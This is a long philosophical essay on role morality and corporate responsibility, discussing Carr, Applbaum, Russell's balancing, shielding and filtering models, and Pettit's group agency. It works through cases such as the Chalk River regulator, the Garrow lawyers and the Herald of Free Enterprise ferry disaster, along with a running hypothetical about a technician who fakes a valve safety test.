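Most people affected by a company are in a different position. The College of Charleston teaching notes *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* object that it isn't clear that everyone involved in business has accepted these rules. They add that people can choose not to play poker but are forced to take part in business, where their livelihoods are at stake. The person who died when the boiler burst may never have heard of the valve maker, let alone agreed to let it bluff about safety.

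*Of Dice and Men* makes a different objection, that Carr writes as though "games" and "poker" meant the same thing. Only some games involve bluffing; a sprinter, for example, can't bluff her way to the finishing line. So even if business is a game, we still have to ask whether it permits deception. Friedman also wrote about the "rules of the game", and his rules forbid deception.

Applbaum separates claims that Carr tends to conflate. Voters may expect politicians to lie about their opponents without consenting to it, just as a driver who expects a garage to overcharge her hasn't agreed to be overcharged. Applbaum also distinguishes what the rules of a game allow from what is fair to the other players.

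Applbaum thinks that fairness offers the best defence of some sharp practices. Philosophers usually appeal to fair play to show that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share of the work. Applbaum uses it to argue that some conduct is permissible. For example, a negotiator who has happily profited from other people's acceptance of bluffing may have no complaint when somebody bluffs her. This argument has to meet strict conditions, though, and it is hard to see how it could apply to someone who never willingly took part in the practice.

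### Dividing the moral labour

In a criminal trial, one lawyer argues for conviction and the other for acquittal, in the hope that this leads to better verdicts than if both tried to be fair. Defenders of markets make a similar argument for letting companies each pursue their own profit. The manager at the valve maker could likewise say that his job was to worry about delivery dates and the testers' was to worry about safety.

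Applbaum notes that people make this argument with very different degrees of confidence. Some say it is better for everyone to pursue narrow aims than for everyone to consider everything. Others say only that if some people are partisan, it is best if all are, though it might be better if none were. People often defend the training of soldiers and lawyers this way. The most modest claim is that the institution keeps the bad effects of partisanship under control.

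Whichever claim people make, they need to explain how the narrow aims lead to a good result and show that the necessary conditions hold. The manager's division of labour works only if the testers are free to fail a batch. If his deadline stops them from doing so, he can't rely on them to take care of safety.

Showing that an institution is good also doesn't show that a person in it may do what it allows. Applbaum points out that it may be good for a society to contain many conflicting beliefs, but this gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one. Applbaum also holds that when people are violated, other people do it, not "invisible hands." Lawmakers might sensibly decide not to police every conversation between buyers and sellers, but a salesman who uses that freedom to mislead a confused pensioner still wrongs her.

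### Lawyering and lying

A professional may also deny that she did the thing people accuse her of. A lawyer may say that she was advocating, not lying, and an executive may say that her company merely failed to perform a contract, not that it broke a promise. Some acts do exist only within a practice. Nobody could strike out before baseball existed, and it makes no sense to ask whether striking out is wrong outside the game. If all of a lawyer's acts are like this, it also makes no sense to ask how her role can permit what would otherwise be wrong, because nobody could do those acts outside the practice of law.

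Applbaum replies that the earlier descriptions still apply. When a lawyer deliberately gets a jury to believe something she knows is false, she is deceiving people as well as advocating. The same goes for descriptions of the person. She is still herself while she occupies the role, so a nasty thing done in the role is something she did. The technician who, in the company's terms, released a batch also wrote down a number that she knew was false.

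This argument is convincing, but it doesn't prove that such acts are wrong. A surgeon can also still be described as someone who cuts people open with a knife, yet surgery isn't wrong, because the patient has agreed to it and expects to benefit. An act that can still be described as deceiving or wounding someone needs a justification, which it sometimes has.

### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson was the executioner of Paris under Louis XVI. He kept his job after the French Revolution and executed the king, then the leaders of one defeated faction after another, often people he had worked for. In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) uses Sanson to test how far a professional can defend himself by appealing to his role. He imagines Sanson debating the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, go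 through the argument.

Mercier says that Sanson kills people for pay. Sanson answers that soldiers and doctors get paid too. He says that the courts decide who should die, and that if he acted on his own opinion of each sentence, he would be replacing the rule of law with his personal whims. Mercier replies that the law requires executions but doesn't require anyone in particular to become an executioner.

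Sanson thinks it is incoherent to approve of capital punishment but condemn the executioner. He argues that he acts in Mercier's name, so if he is to blame, Mercier is too. Mercier replies that perhaps society should abolish capital punishment, since it turns men into killers.

Sanson insists that he isn't a mere instrument. He believes his work preserves public order by keeping killing in the hands of the state, and he would resign if the state became too unstable for that to be true. But he admits he would execute an innocent man if an authorised court had condemned him. Mercier says that if only a bad man can do an executioner's job well, then it is immoral to do it well.

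Sanson's best reply is that we should judge his role as a whole, not each act it requires. He argues that if he refused to carry out sentences he disagreed with, the people he did kill would be people he personally wanted dead, and he would be an assassin. Mercier points out that he is only asking Sanson to refuse sometimes, not to kill anyone the courts haven't condemned.

Mercier seems to be right about this. An executioner can accept the court's verdict in a doubtful case and still refuse to kill a man he knows is innocent. Refusing wouldn't turn every other execution into a personal decision, just as a nurse who refuses to give an obviously fatal dose doesn't take over the doctor's other prescriptions.

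Still, Sanson has a better case than many employees. His role had a serious public purpose, and a court had considered each prisoner's case before it reached him. Applbaum also contrasts him with Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who hid behind orders and official language. Sanson knew exactly what he was doing and could explain why he thought it was worthwhile. The technician would struggle to do the same, and no court had approved supplying customers with faulty valves.

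### Three models of a role

*Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) distinguishes three views of how a role changes what a person should do. It describes them in terms of reasons, meaning considerations for or against an act, such as the fact that it would hurt someone.

- On the *balancing* model, a role gives its holder reasons that she wouldn't otherwise have. She has to weigh them against all the reasons that apply to her simply as a person, and do what is best supported overall.
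- On the *shielding* model, a legitimate role comes with its own moral code. While she is acting in the role, reasons from outside it don't apply to her, however strong they are.
- On the *filtering* model, which Russell prefers, a legitimate role excludes some outside reasons but not others. She weighs whatever gets through the filter together with the reasons the role gives her.

Applbaum and the legal philosopher David Luban both hold a balancing view. In Luban's four-step method, which Wasserman quotes, the person shows that the institution is morally good, that its structure requires her role, that her obligation is essential to the role, and that the obligation requires the act. The act is justified only if all this outweighs the harm it does.

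In Luban's example, a logistics officer for a famine relief charity needs trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him sending someone to murder a man that night, and he tells her she won't get the trucks if the man is warned and escapes. Luban thinks she can justify keeping silent because the trucks will save many lives, but that an anthropologist who needed to keep silent for her research couldn't, because research isn't important enough.

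The officer's job doesn't seem to matter much here, since a passing volunteer who needed the same trucks for the same villagers would have nearly the same justification. Wasserman makes a similar complaint, calling Luban's approach more a refinement of common morality than an alternative to it.

Russell's main example of a shielding theorist is Tim Dare, who calls his view the indirect approach. Dare holds that ordinary morality helps determine which roles are legitimate, but that a person in a role should follow its rules as they stand. She may campaign to change a rule, but she may not ignore it just because she thinks breaking it would serve its purpose better.

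Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, defended a similar view. If someone asks whether the prime minister is doing a good job, a cabinet minister has to say yes, an opposition frontbencher has to say no, and a civil servant has to refuse to answer. A media commentator can say what he thinks, but Quinlan says it would be silly to suppose that this makes him more moral than the others.

But Quinlan also says that no role overrides basic moral requirements such as honesty and avoiding gratuitous hurt. Russell objects that a shielding theorist can't easily explain why these reasons from outside the role still count when others don't. He finds the same difficulty in Friedman, whose view of managers resembles shielding but who still expects them to respect ethical custom.

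The filtering model draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who introduced the idea of an exclusionary reason. This is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are. In Raz's example, an officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives Jeremy strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that the friend may be right, but says it isn't for him to decide. He means that he shouldn't act on the friend's reasons at all, whether or not the order outweighs them.

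If the officer had told Jeremy to torture the tradesman, he should have refused. The order excludes some reasons, such as the inconvenience to the owner, but not the reasons against torture. So anyone who relies on an exclusionary reason has to work out which reasons it excludes.

Russell applies this to roles in general. The weight of a role's ordinary reasons depends on how well justified the role is, which is a matter of degree. Whether the role can exclude other reasons depends on whether it is legitimate, which he treats as a yes-or-no question. If a role excludes nothing, the filtering and balancing models give the same results.

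### The nuclear regulator

Linda Keen was president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission in November 2007, when a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut down for maintenance. Inspectors learned that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators, and the commission decided to keep the reactor closed until the generators were installed. But the reactor was one of the few in the world that made medical isotopes, which are used in scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals began to run short of them.

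The prime minister and the minister of natural resources pressed Keen to let the reactor reopen at once. She refused, saying the commission had no authority to consider the isotopes. Parliament then voted unanimously to restart the reactor, and the government soon removed her from her post. Keen estimated the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards allow. Workers installed the generators within a few months, and nothing went wrong.

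Russell assumes that Parliament was right and that, all things considered, it was better to reopen the reactor. The balancing model then seems to imply that Keen should have approved the reopening herself. It also implies that she reasoned wrongly about the decision, since she refused to weigh the shortage at all.

The other two models support Keen. She had to decide whether the reactor met the safety standards, and her role did not allow her to consider the shortage of isotopes. Russell argues that independent regulators serve no purpose if they set aside their mandate whenever something else looks more important. This is especially true of nuclear safety, which other people are likely to neglect. Keen did not object to Parliament overruling her, but she did object to ministers pressuring her to change her ruling.

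### The buried bodies

In 1973, Robert Garrow murdered a camper in upstate New York. He told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had killed two other teenagers and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers went to look and found them. They told nobody for months, even when the parents appealed to them for information. They hinted to prosecutors that they could help solve two murders in return for a lighter sentence for Garrow, but the prosecutors refused. The secret came out at the trial.

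Many people were outraged, and Armani and Belge received death threats. Other lawyers largely supported them. Prosecutors charged Belge with failing to report a dead body, but the judge dismissed the charge and praised him for keeping to his obligations.

Luban thinks the balancing model justifies the silence of Garrow's lawyers. People accused of crimes need protection against a powerful state, and they can't get it unless they can speak freely to their lawyers. Garrow's lawyers therefore had strong reasons to keep his secret.

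Wasserman replies that Luban has confused one act with a general practice. The practice of keeping secrets may well be necessary for fair trials, but an anonymous tip about the bodies would have done it little or no damage and would have ended the families' uncertainty. The officer in the charity case had to stay silent to get the trucks, whereas the lawyers didn't have to stay silent to preserve criminal defence in the United States.

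Wasserman thinks Luban's method is better suited to lawmakers. They may have good reason to require strict secrecy, since lawyers who could make exceptions might make far too many. But a lawyer who is sure her own case is exceptional learns little from this about what to do. Wasserman thinks that if Armani and Belge were justified, it was because of ordinary duties, such as keeping a promise to their client.

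On the shielding model, if the rules required silence, the parents' suffering had no bearing on what the lawyers should do. This is hard to accept, and it doesn't fit how Armani felt. He later described being torn between his client's right to a proper defence and the breaking hearts of the parents.

Russell thinks the lawyers were obliged to keep silent, but that the case was hard. In his view, their role barred them from acting on some very strong reasons without making those reasons any weaker. Raz says people in this position typically have "a peculiar feeling of unease". It was also unclear how much the role ruled out, because the professional code of the time was confusing and might have allowed an exception. The current code permits lawyers to reveal secrets for only a few reasons, and Russell says none of them would have applied.

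The filtering model describes Armani's conflict well, but it doesn't settle whether he was right. Someone who thinks the lawyers should have told the parents can accept the whole model and still say that the filter shouldn't have excluded the parents' suffering. We would have to answer her by going back to what the secrecy is for and how much good it does.

### The tobacco lobbyist

In the 2005 satirical film *Thank You for Smoking*, Nick Naylor is the tobacco industry's chief lobbyist. He charms talk-show audiences, gets cigarettes into films and persuades politicians not to put poison labels on the packets. He avoids outright lies but relies on half-truths and changing the subject. He tells his son that the job takes "moral flexibility", and that if murderers deserve a defence, so do multinational corporations.

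Under the balancing model, a man whose work helps to keep people smoking is clearly acting wrongly. The work has little value, so he ought to resign or do it badly. Under the shielding model, he does nothing wrong as long as his role is legitimate, even if some people may find the job too distasteful to do themselves.

Russell finds both answers too simple. He treats Naylor's role as legitimate because Naylor serves a lawful business by lawful means in a democracy, but he doesn't want to equate Naylor with Keen. He distinguishes them by asking whether the role *requires* its holder to ignore certain reasons or merely *permits* it.

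Keen's role required her to ignore the isotope shortage. Taking it into account would have breached her duty, so it is unfair to criticise her for ignoring it. Naylor's role permits him to ignore the harm that smoking does, but it leaves him a lot of discretion, and he could do his job more honestly without breaching any duty. So we can ask why he doesn't, and it isn't enough for him to reply that he is allowed to. Similarly, someone who uses his right to free speech to insult people is within his rights but still obnoxious.

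Russell suggests that much of business may be like this. Even if managers are permitted to pay the lowest wages that people will accept, their employees can still fairly call them greedy when they could have paid more.

This distinction is useful, because many employees who say "my job allows it" mean that nobody would have stopped them. But it also makes the amount of criticism an employee deserves depend on how much freedom her employer gives her. If a tobacco company gave its lobbyist a detailed script and forbade him to depart from it, his permission would become more like a duty, and he would seem to deserve less criticism for saying the same misleading things. Russell notes that, according to the philosopher Joseph Heath, managers' accountability to shareholders does turn some of their permissions into obligations.

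Mercier's point about the hangman applies here. Even if the script determines what a tobacco lobbyist has to say, no one has to be a tobacco lobbyist. Naylor chose as a private person to take the job and to stay in it, and we can criticise him for both choices.

### Does a person in a role still face every reason?

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Russell by late 2026, but Applbaum and Luban had already objected to views like his. Applbaum says that people in roles are still persons, so they face all the reasons that persons face. According to Wasserman, Luban says that only a "moral prig" or a moral monster could stick rigidly to an exclusionary reason, because decent people can't always ignore the consequences of what they do.

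Another worry is that people find it very hard to live with integrity when the standards of their role clash with their personal morality. *Moral Disjunction and Role Coadunation in Business and the Professions* (2024) describes a manager who may have high moral standards in private life but thinks it appropriate to bully subordinates into working harder.

Russell replies that filtering doesn't mean giving up moral judgment. A person has to judge what her role excludes, which can be difficult. When she takes on the role, she also commits herself *as a person* to acting as it requires. He thinks keeping this commitment under pressure, as Keen did, is a kind of integrity.

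This is a better reply to Luban than to Applbaum. The parents of the dead teenagers made no commitment to Garrow's lawyers, and they could reasonably ask why an arrangement between other people should stop their suffering from counting.

A balancing theorist may also be able to explain why Keen was right. If a regulator gives in to ministers once, they will press harder the next time. Parliament was better placed to judge the shortage, and it could act within weeks. These are ordinary reasons for Keen to leave the decision to Parliament, and she could weigh them against the shortage. Russell finds it hard to see how anyone could explain the case this way without abandoning the balancing model. But on this explanation Keen still weighs every reason, including those about who should decide.

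The balancing theorist does have trouble with a variant of the case. Suppose Keen could have relaxed the standard without anyone noticing, so that no minister felt encouraged. Most of the reasons for leaving the decision to Parliament would then be much weaker, and the balance might favour reopening the reactor. Many people would still think that a safety regulator shouldn't do this, and filtering explains why.

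Filtering is harder to defend if Parliament couldn't have acted quickly, a case in which Russell says we might judge Keen differently. Suppose it couldn't meet for six months and thousands of patients would die in the meantime. Hardly anyone would want her to ignore those deaths. But if she may act on the excluded reasons once they are strong enough, she has to keep weighing them to know when they are, and then they aren't really excluded.

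Russell could answer that a role excludes a concern only while somebody else can deal with it. That condition seems sensible, and it would apply to many company jobs. The valve maker's clerk may leave safety to the testers and ship whatever they have passed. If she learns that they are faking the results, nobody is dealing with safety anymore, and she can't keep leaving it to them.

### Which corporate roles are legitimate

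On both the shielding and the filtering model, a role must be legitimate before it can exclude anything. Russell sets a fairly low standard for legitimacy. An institution can be unfair or inefficient and still meet it, much as a badly drafted law can still be one that people ought to obey. Eichmann's role fails because he served a wholly evil institution.

Russell acknowledges that other political philosophers have set a much higher standard, perhaps so high that no actual institution has met it. If they are right, no corporate role can exclude any moral reasons, and we must go back to weighing reasons against each other. If the standard is low, a cigarette company can create roles that exclude moral reasons just as a nuclear safety commission can.

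Legitimacy alone might also not make a particular employee's duties binding. Sciaraffa argues that someone who identifies with her role has an important reason to do what it requires, because doing so gives her life meaning and self-determination. That reason would apply to Keen, but not to a clerk who took the first job she could find and doesn't care about valves. The clerk may still have a duty because she agreed to do the work.

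Russell thinks the best example of filtering in business ethics is Heath's market failures approach. Heath holds that businesspeople may set aside many ordinary moral concerns because competition makes markets efficient, but that they must not undermine that efficiency. A market is efficient when nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. On this view, a manager may cut prices even if this ruins a family shop, but he must not agree with his rivals to keep prices high.

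Heath even allows businesspeople to set aside honesty, within limits. But false safety certificates are hard to defend as efficient, because customers who can't tell good valves from bad may pay for bad ones.

Russell mentions three ways to object to Heath's approach if it seems too lenient, for example about wages. Critics can go back to balancing, deny that business roles are legitimate, or argue that the filter should let through some reasons of fairness as well as efficiency. He thinks the last is the most promising, but that critics need a systematic account of which reasons get through. Without one, defenders of a filter can too easily exclude whatever reasons they find inconvenient.

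### The technician, the director and the manager

The technician may not fake the result under any of the three models. On the balancing model, the risk that a boiler will burst far outweighs meeting a deadline. On the shielding model, she should follow the rules of her role, and a safety tester's role is to record what she finds. The engineer's instruction doesn't become one of those rules just because he is senior to her.

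Suppose an unwritten rule at the plant was that technicians record whatever the engineers want. Applbaum would accept that such a role could exist, since he thinks the rules of a role needn't be morally good. But a role that consists of deceiving customers about safety is not legitimate, even by Russell's undemanding standard, so it couldn't shield the technician or exclude any reasons.

The filtering model goes further, because a tester's role plausibly excludes the deadline from consideration. Like Keen, the technician was responsible for checking and was under pressure from people who wanted a quick approval. The technician's case was easier than Keen's, because no patients were waiting for the valves. If someone had to weigh a late delivery against safety, the technician could have recorded a fail and left the decision to somebody with the authority to make it.

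A role may also require more than refusing. In *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, Collins discusses a financial advisor who can pass probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments. Her title suggests that the role itself may oblige someone in this position to get its demands changed. If engineers at the valve maker regularly ask for false results, the technicians may have a duty as testers to challenge this.

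The director might say that he owed it to the shareholders to keep selling. Friedman's conditions rule out this defence if the director knew that customers were getting false certificates. If he knew only that there had been warnings, his position is less clear, but acting on warnings was part of his job, so his role can't have excluded them from consideration.

The manager has the best claim to a justification, since companies need deadlines and somebody has to set them. His role lets him ignore many things, such as his staff's preference for a quieter week. It probably doesn't require him to ignore them, so his staff can still call him inconsiderate. But if he allowed too little time for proper testing, his role doesn't let him ignore the tests that would have to be skipped.

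## Can blame belong to the corporation instead of its members?

An employee with no excuse or justification left can still say that the company did it. People often talk this way. A headline such as "Valve maker sold faulty parts" doesn't mention a technician, an engineer or a director, and each of them might be glad to let the company take the blame.

This defence works only if the valve maker itself can be responsible for a death and its responsibility replaces that of the people who work there. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether companies can be responsible, but even if they can, their employees may be no less responsible. When two assassins each fire a fatal bullet, both are fully responsible for the death, and the same could be true of a company and its employee.

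The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the idea that groups are moral agents distinct from their members, and that their responsibility comes from what they do as groups rather than from the free will of individuals. On this view, a company might be to blame when most of its members are not.

### How a company could have intentions

Peter French made the best-known early case for this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He thought that to hold someone accountable for an event, we normally have to suppose that she caused it by acting intentionally. A company can therefore be accountable only if it has intentions of its own, which can't just be a summary of what people in it wanted.

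French found those intentions in what he called the corporation's internal decision structure. It combines an organisation chart, which sets out who has which powers, with rules, including the corporation's established policies, for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's.

Suppose the valve maker's board votes to halve the number of testers. One director finds the figures persuasive, another wants to please the chairman, and a third wants the meeting to end. But the board has the power to decide this, it voted in the proper way, and the company has a long-standing policy of cutting costs. French could therefore say that the company cut the number of testers to save money, whatever the directors' private motives were. If the same people had agreed to the cut informally, outside a board meeting, it would not have been the company's decision.

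French's account makes it too easy for a company to disown what its employees do. The valve maker's handbook presumably tells technicians to fail faulty valves. On a strict reading, the technician wasn't carrying out a corporate decision when she faked the result, so the company didn't fake it. A defender of French could reply that a company's real policy is whatever it regularly lets people do, but then we need to look well beyond the organisation chart to find that policy.

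### Whether a company has a mind or a body

In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, Manuel Velasquez (1983) argued that the person in whom an act originates is responsible for it. An act originates in a person if she intends to do it and carries out that intention by moving a body she directly controls. A company has no mind to form intentions and no body to move. The technician physically wrote the false number, so on this view the technician is responsible for writing it and the company isn't.

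The requirement about bodies looks too strict, because it seems to let off a man who hires an assassin. Velasquez could reply that the man intentionally moved his own mouth when he gave the order. But if someone can be responsible for a death he causes through another person's free act, then the fact that companies always act through other people is not a decisive objection to blaming them.

The remaining requirement, about minds, is harder to dismiss. Velasquez returned to it in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), where he argued that companies have only "as-if" intentions. Similarly, we might say that a thermostat wants to keep a room at 20 degrees without thinking it deserves praise for doing so.

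He also argued that a central argument for corporate agency rests on a mistake related to the fallacy of division, which is assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. A choir can be loud when none of its singers is. Inferring that each singer is loud would be the fallacy of division. The related mistake would be inferring that the choir is an extra singer. Similarly, a company can do things that no employee does alone without being a further agent.

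Strudler is also sceptical of corporate moral agency. He finds problems in several theories of it and thinks these problems cast deep doubt on the idea itself and on punishing corporations.

Velasquez also objected that we can't punish a company without making some of its members suffer, and they may be innocent. Kaiserman replies that punishing individuals also hurts innocent people. When a court sends a father to prison, his children suffer, but we don't usually think this makes the sentence unjust, because their suffering is a side effect. The comparison isn't perfect, since employees are arguably part of their company in a way that children aren't part of their father. But it shows that harm to innocent people doesn't automatically rule out a punishment.

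### A decision that nobody agrees with

Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) defends corporate responsibility with an argument about voting, which he developed further with Christian List in *Group Agency* (2011). In a simplified version of Pettit's example, three co-owners of a company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to protect themselves against electrocution at work. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the remedy would work and the cost is bearable.

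| | Is the danger serious? | Would the remedy work? | Is the cost bearable? | Should we pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Cora** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote directly on whether to pay, they reject it 3–0. If they instead vote on the three questions and let the answers decide, each question passes 2–1, and the company pays for the remedy although everyone in it thinks it shouldn't.

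The direct vote has its own problem, because it can make the company contradict itself. If the company has also voted on the three questions, it is committed to saying that the danger is serious, the remedy works, the cost is bearable, and these are good enough reasons to pay, yet it has decided not to pay. Nobody could rely on a company that regularly did this.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a method accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only members' opinions on that question. Such a method can't guarantee that the group's answers to connected questions like these will be complete and consistent. Pettit concludes that a group that wants to be consistent sometimes has to adopt a view that most or all of its members reject, and that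 in this sense it has a mind of its own.

Pettit thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is better, and has enough control to act on that judgment. Companies clearly face such choices, and their members can vote on which option is better. It is harder to show that a company has control, because its employees always do the actual work.

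Pettit answers with an analogy. If you boil water in a sealed flask, the flask will eventually break. A particular molecule triggers the crack, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange things so that somebody will carry out its decision, whoever that is.

This does little to excuse the technician. Unlike a molecule hitting the glass, she could have refused to fake the result. Pettit himself holds that people who carry out a company's decisions can be responsible for doing so, alongside the company.

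### What the vote shows about individuals

Ana, Ben and Cora may share the blame even though each of them opposed what the company did. Every question passed by a single vote, so any one of them could have stopped the payment by changing one answer. Ana, for example, only had to say that the remedy wouldn't work. In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024), Lars Moen objects to arguments like Pettit's by pointing out that members can vote strategically.

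It would be strange to blame Ana for answering honestly, though. A better criticism is that all three could see the conclusion once the votes were counted, and any of them could have pointed out that nobody believed it and asked to discuss it again. If they said nothing, they can't blame the voting rule for the result.

In a large company, however, there may be no moment when everyone sees the result. Suppose the valve maker ships a doubtful batch only if the fault is minor, the customers' boilers run at low pressure and a delay would be ruinous. Engineering checks the first condition, sales the second and finance the third. All three say yes, and a computer releases the batch. Each department knew enough to doubt the other two answers and would have objected if it had seen them.

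This comes closer to what philosophers call a responsibility void, in which an organisation is responsible for a harm but no individual is. But somebody chose to let a computer combine the answers without anyone checking them, so whether there is a void depends on whether that person should have seen the danger.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized just outside the harbour, and 193 people died.

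The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but didn't. The captain couldn't see them from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise.

The official inquiry, led by Mr Justice Sheen, also blamed the company. Its ferries had sailed with their doors open before, and managers on shore had dismissed captains' requests for warning lights on the bridge. The inquiry found failings in monitoring, design and safety procedures, and Sheen wrote that the company was infected with a "disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

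An inquest jury decided that the victims had been unlawfully killed, and prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In 1990, the judge stopped the case against the company and five of the individuals, and the prosecution dropped the charges against the other two. The case depended on whether it was obvious to the defendants that the ferry might sail with its doors open. Poor communication inside the company helped the defence because it left prosecutors unable to prove that the defendants had known about the earlier incidents.

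The company escaped for a related reason. Under English law at the time, a company could be convicted of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "controlling mind" was guilty. Prosecutors couldn't add together the smaller failings of several people.

Pettit uses the ferry to argue that we need to hold companies responsible as well as people. If a badly run company can cause a disaster while each person in it has a good enough excuse, then blaming only individuals leaves some of the responsibility unassigned. Worse, people could deliberately set up an organisation so that it does harm and nobody has to answer for it.

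### Whether the ferry disaster was a void

Kaiserman doubts that real responsibility voids exist, because blame may be traceable to managers who could have fixed the company's procedures years earlier. He adds that if the courts can't trace blame this way, the fault lies with the law, not with our practice of holding people responsible.

The ferry is also a poor example of a case where no individual was at fault. The inquiry suspended the captain's certificate for a year and the first officer's for two. When a criminal trial collapses, prosecutors have failed to prove their case, but several people may still be seriously to blame.

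People often do terrible harm through small lapses, even when no company is involved. A driver who glances at her phone can kill a family, and we don't conclude that some other agent must also be to blame. So even if the individuals' faults look too small for 193 deaths, as Thompson might say, that doesn't show that the corporation was to blame as well.

Tracing has limits too. A ferry company's procedures might develop over thirty years through a series of sensible changes, without anyone having the job of reviewing them as a whole or any reason to think this was a problem. If an accident resulted, Kaiserman would presumably have to call it a misfortune. Pettit could say that the company should have known better, because its files contained all the information it needed, even though no single employee had seen all of it. That answer is appealing, but it is odd to say the company should have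 known if nobody had a duty to read the files.

In a more ordinary case, a company is the only one left to blame because the responsible people have died or moved on by the time anyone finds out what happened. Kaiserman doesn't count this as a puzzling responsibility void, since individuals were responsible at the time.

Britain has since made it easier to convict companies. Under a 2007 law on corporate manslaughter, a company can be guilty if it causes a death through a gross failure in how it organises its activities and its senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. Jurors can consider the failings of several managers together. Prosecutors can't charge individuals with assisting in corporate manslaughter, but they can still charge them with manslaughter.

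Other British reforms make a company's guilt depend on an individual's. Under a 2023 law, a company is guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within his authority. In February 2025, the government introduced a bill to extend this rule to crimes in general. These reforms make it harder for companies to escape liability when a manager is guilty, but they would not cover cases where no individual is guilty.

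### Whether the company's blame reduces the employee's

Suppose the valve maker really is responsible for the death. The technician still has to show that this makes *her* less responsible.

Many business ethicists have assumed that blaming the corporation leaves less blame for its members. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein, who reject this assumption, call it the summative approach. On this approach, responsibility for each outcome totals 100 percent, so if the company bears 60 percent, its members share the other 40. This is the pie fallacy again, with the company included among those who divide the responsibility.

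Kaiserman tests this idea with two cases. In Terrorist, A belongs to a terrorist organisation and kills V to further its aims, without encouragement from the other members. In Lone Wolf, A does the same thing, but the organisation has recently revoked his membership without his knowledge. Some philosophers would say that the organisation is responsible for the death in Terrorist, because a member's act can count as an act of the group. It clearly isn't responsible in Lone Wolf. But A has the same intention and does the same thing in both cases, so it is hard to believe that he is less responsible in one of them.

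An employee could be in the same position. Suppose a company dismisses a technician by email at nine o'clock, and at ten, before reading it, she fakes a test. The email may matter legally, but it would be absurd for her to say that she would be less to blame for the death if the company had sent it that afternoon.

Some philosophers say that a group's responsibility "distributes" among its members. Kaiserman points out that this is unclear. If members receive a share on top of the responsibility they already have, belonging to a group can only make them more responsible. If the share replaces the responsibility they already have, a killer could become less responsible by joining a large organisation. He thinks a group's responsibility doesn't have to be divided among its members in either way.

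These cases show that being a member of a responsible group doesn't in itself make anyone less responsible, though a company's conduct still can. Kaiserman stipulates that the terrorist organisation did nothing to influence A, whereas companies constantly influence their employees by training them, setting their targets and deciding what they are told. That influence can give an employee an excuse, but only of the ordinary kinds, such as pressure or ignorance.

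### Ludwig's factor model

Ludwig denies that the company is a separate agent. Under what he calls the factor model, any claim that a group is responsible for something has to break down into claims about its members, "with none left over for the group".

Ludwig bases this on an account of group action. "We lifted a bench" can mean that each of us lifted one, or that we all helped lift a single bench. Neither reading requires an extra person to do the lifting. He thinks institutions work the same way. When the US Supreme Court ruled that school segregation was unconstitutional, each justice contributed by voting under a procedure that turns votes into rulings. Some contributions are much less direct, as when an organisation authorises one person to speak for everybody.

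Ludwig also argues directly for the factor model. If a company could be to blame without any of its members having to do anything differently, blaming it would be pointless, because it can change only if they do.

This argument is weaker than it looks because it would show only that blaming a company is useless, not that the company is blameless. Ludwig himself doesn't accept that what it would be useful to say settles who is responsible. Members can also have a duty to change a company without being to blame for what it did. For example, a safety manager who starts the week after the boiler bursts isn't to blame for the accident, but she should fix the testing.

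Ludwig's account of group action is more persuasive, and it handles Pettit's vote fairly well. Ana, Ben and Cora each contributed by answering three questions, and they accepted a rule that turned their answers into a decision. Ludwig can therefore explain the company's strange decision without supposing that the company is an agent in addition to its members. But if all its members, past and present, had good excuses for a harm, he has to accept that nobody was to blame for it, including the company.

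### Can the company and its employees make each other more responsible?

Constantinescu and Kaptein (2015) argue for nearly the opposite of the summative approach. They think a company and its employees can increase each other's responsibility, so responsibility has no fixed total. For example, the company might be 70 percent responsible for an outcome, one employee 80 percent and another 40 percent.

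They imagine a company that maintains aircraft. Its written procedures tell mechanics to replace every worn part immediately. But everyone knows that managers want to save time and money, and hardly anyone follows the procedures or gets punished for ignoring them. Mr Jones, a mechanic, leaves a worn part in place, two inspectors let it pass, and the part causes an accident.

Constantinescu and Kaptein say that responsibility can grow in this way only if the company's culture differs from its official rules and employees follow the culture. If the culture encourages employees to cut corners, the practice becomes more normal each time someone does it. As long as neither the company nor its employees stop it, both become increasingly responsible. The process can also work for praise, if the culture encourages people to be more careful than the rules require.

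The feedback loop is believable, since an unpunished shortcut can quickly become the usual way of doing things in an office. But it isn't clear that one party's responsibility increases the other's. Suppose Mr Jones skips a replacement in January and nine more by December. By then he has done more wrong and has helped to teach his colleagues that nobody minds. This is true because of what he did and what he could foresee, and it would still be true if the company turned out not to be responsible, just as the engineer's psychotic episode made no difference to the technician.

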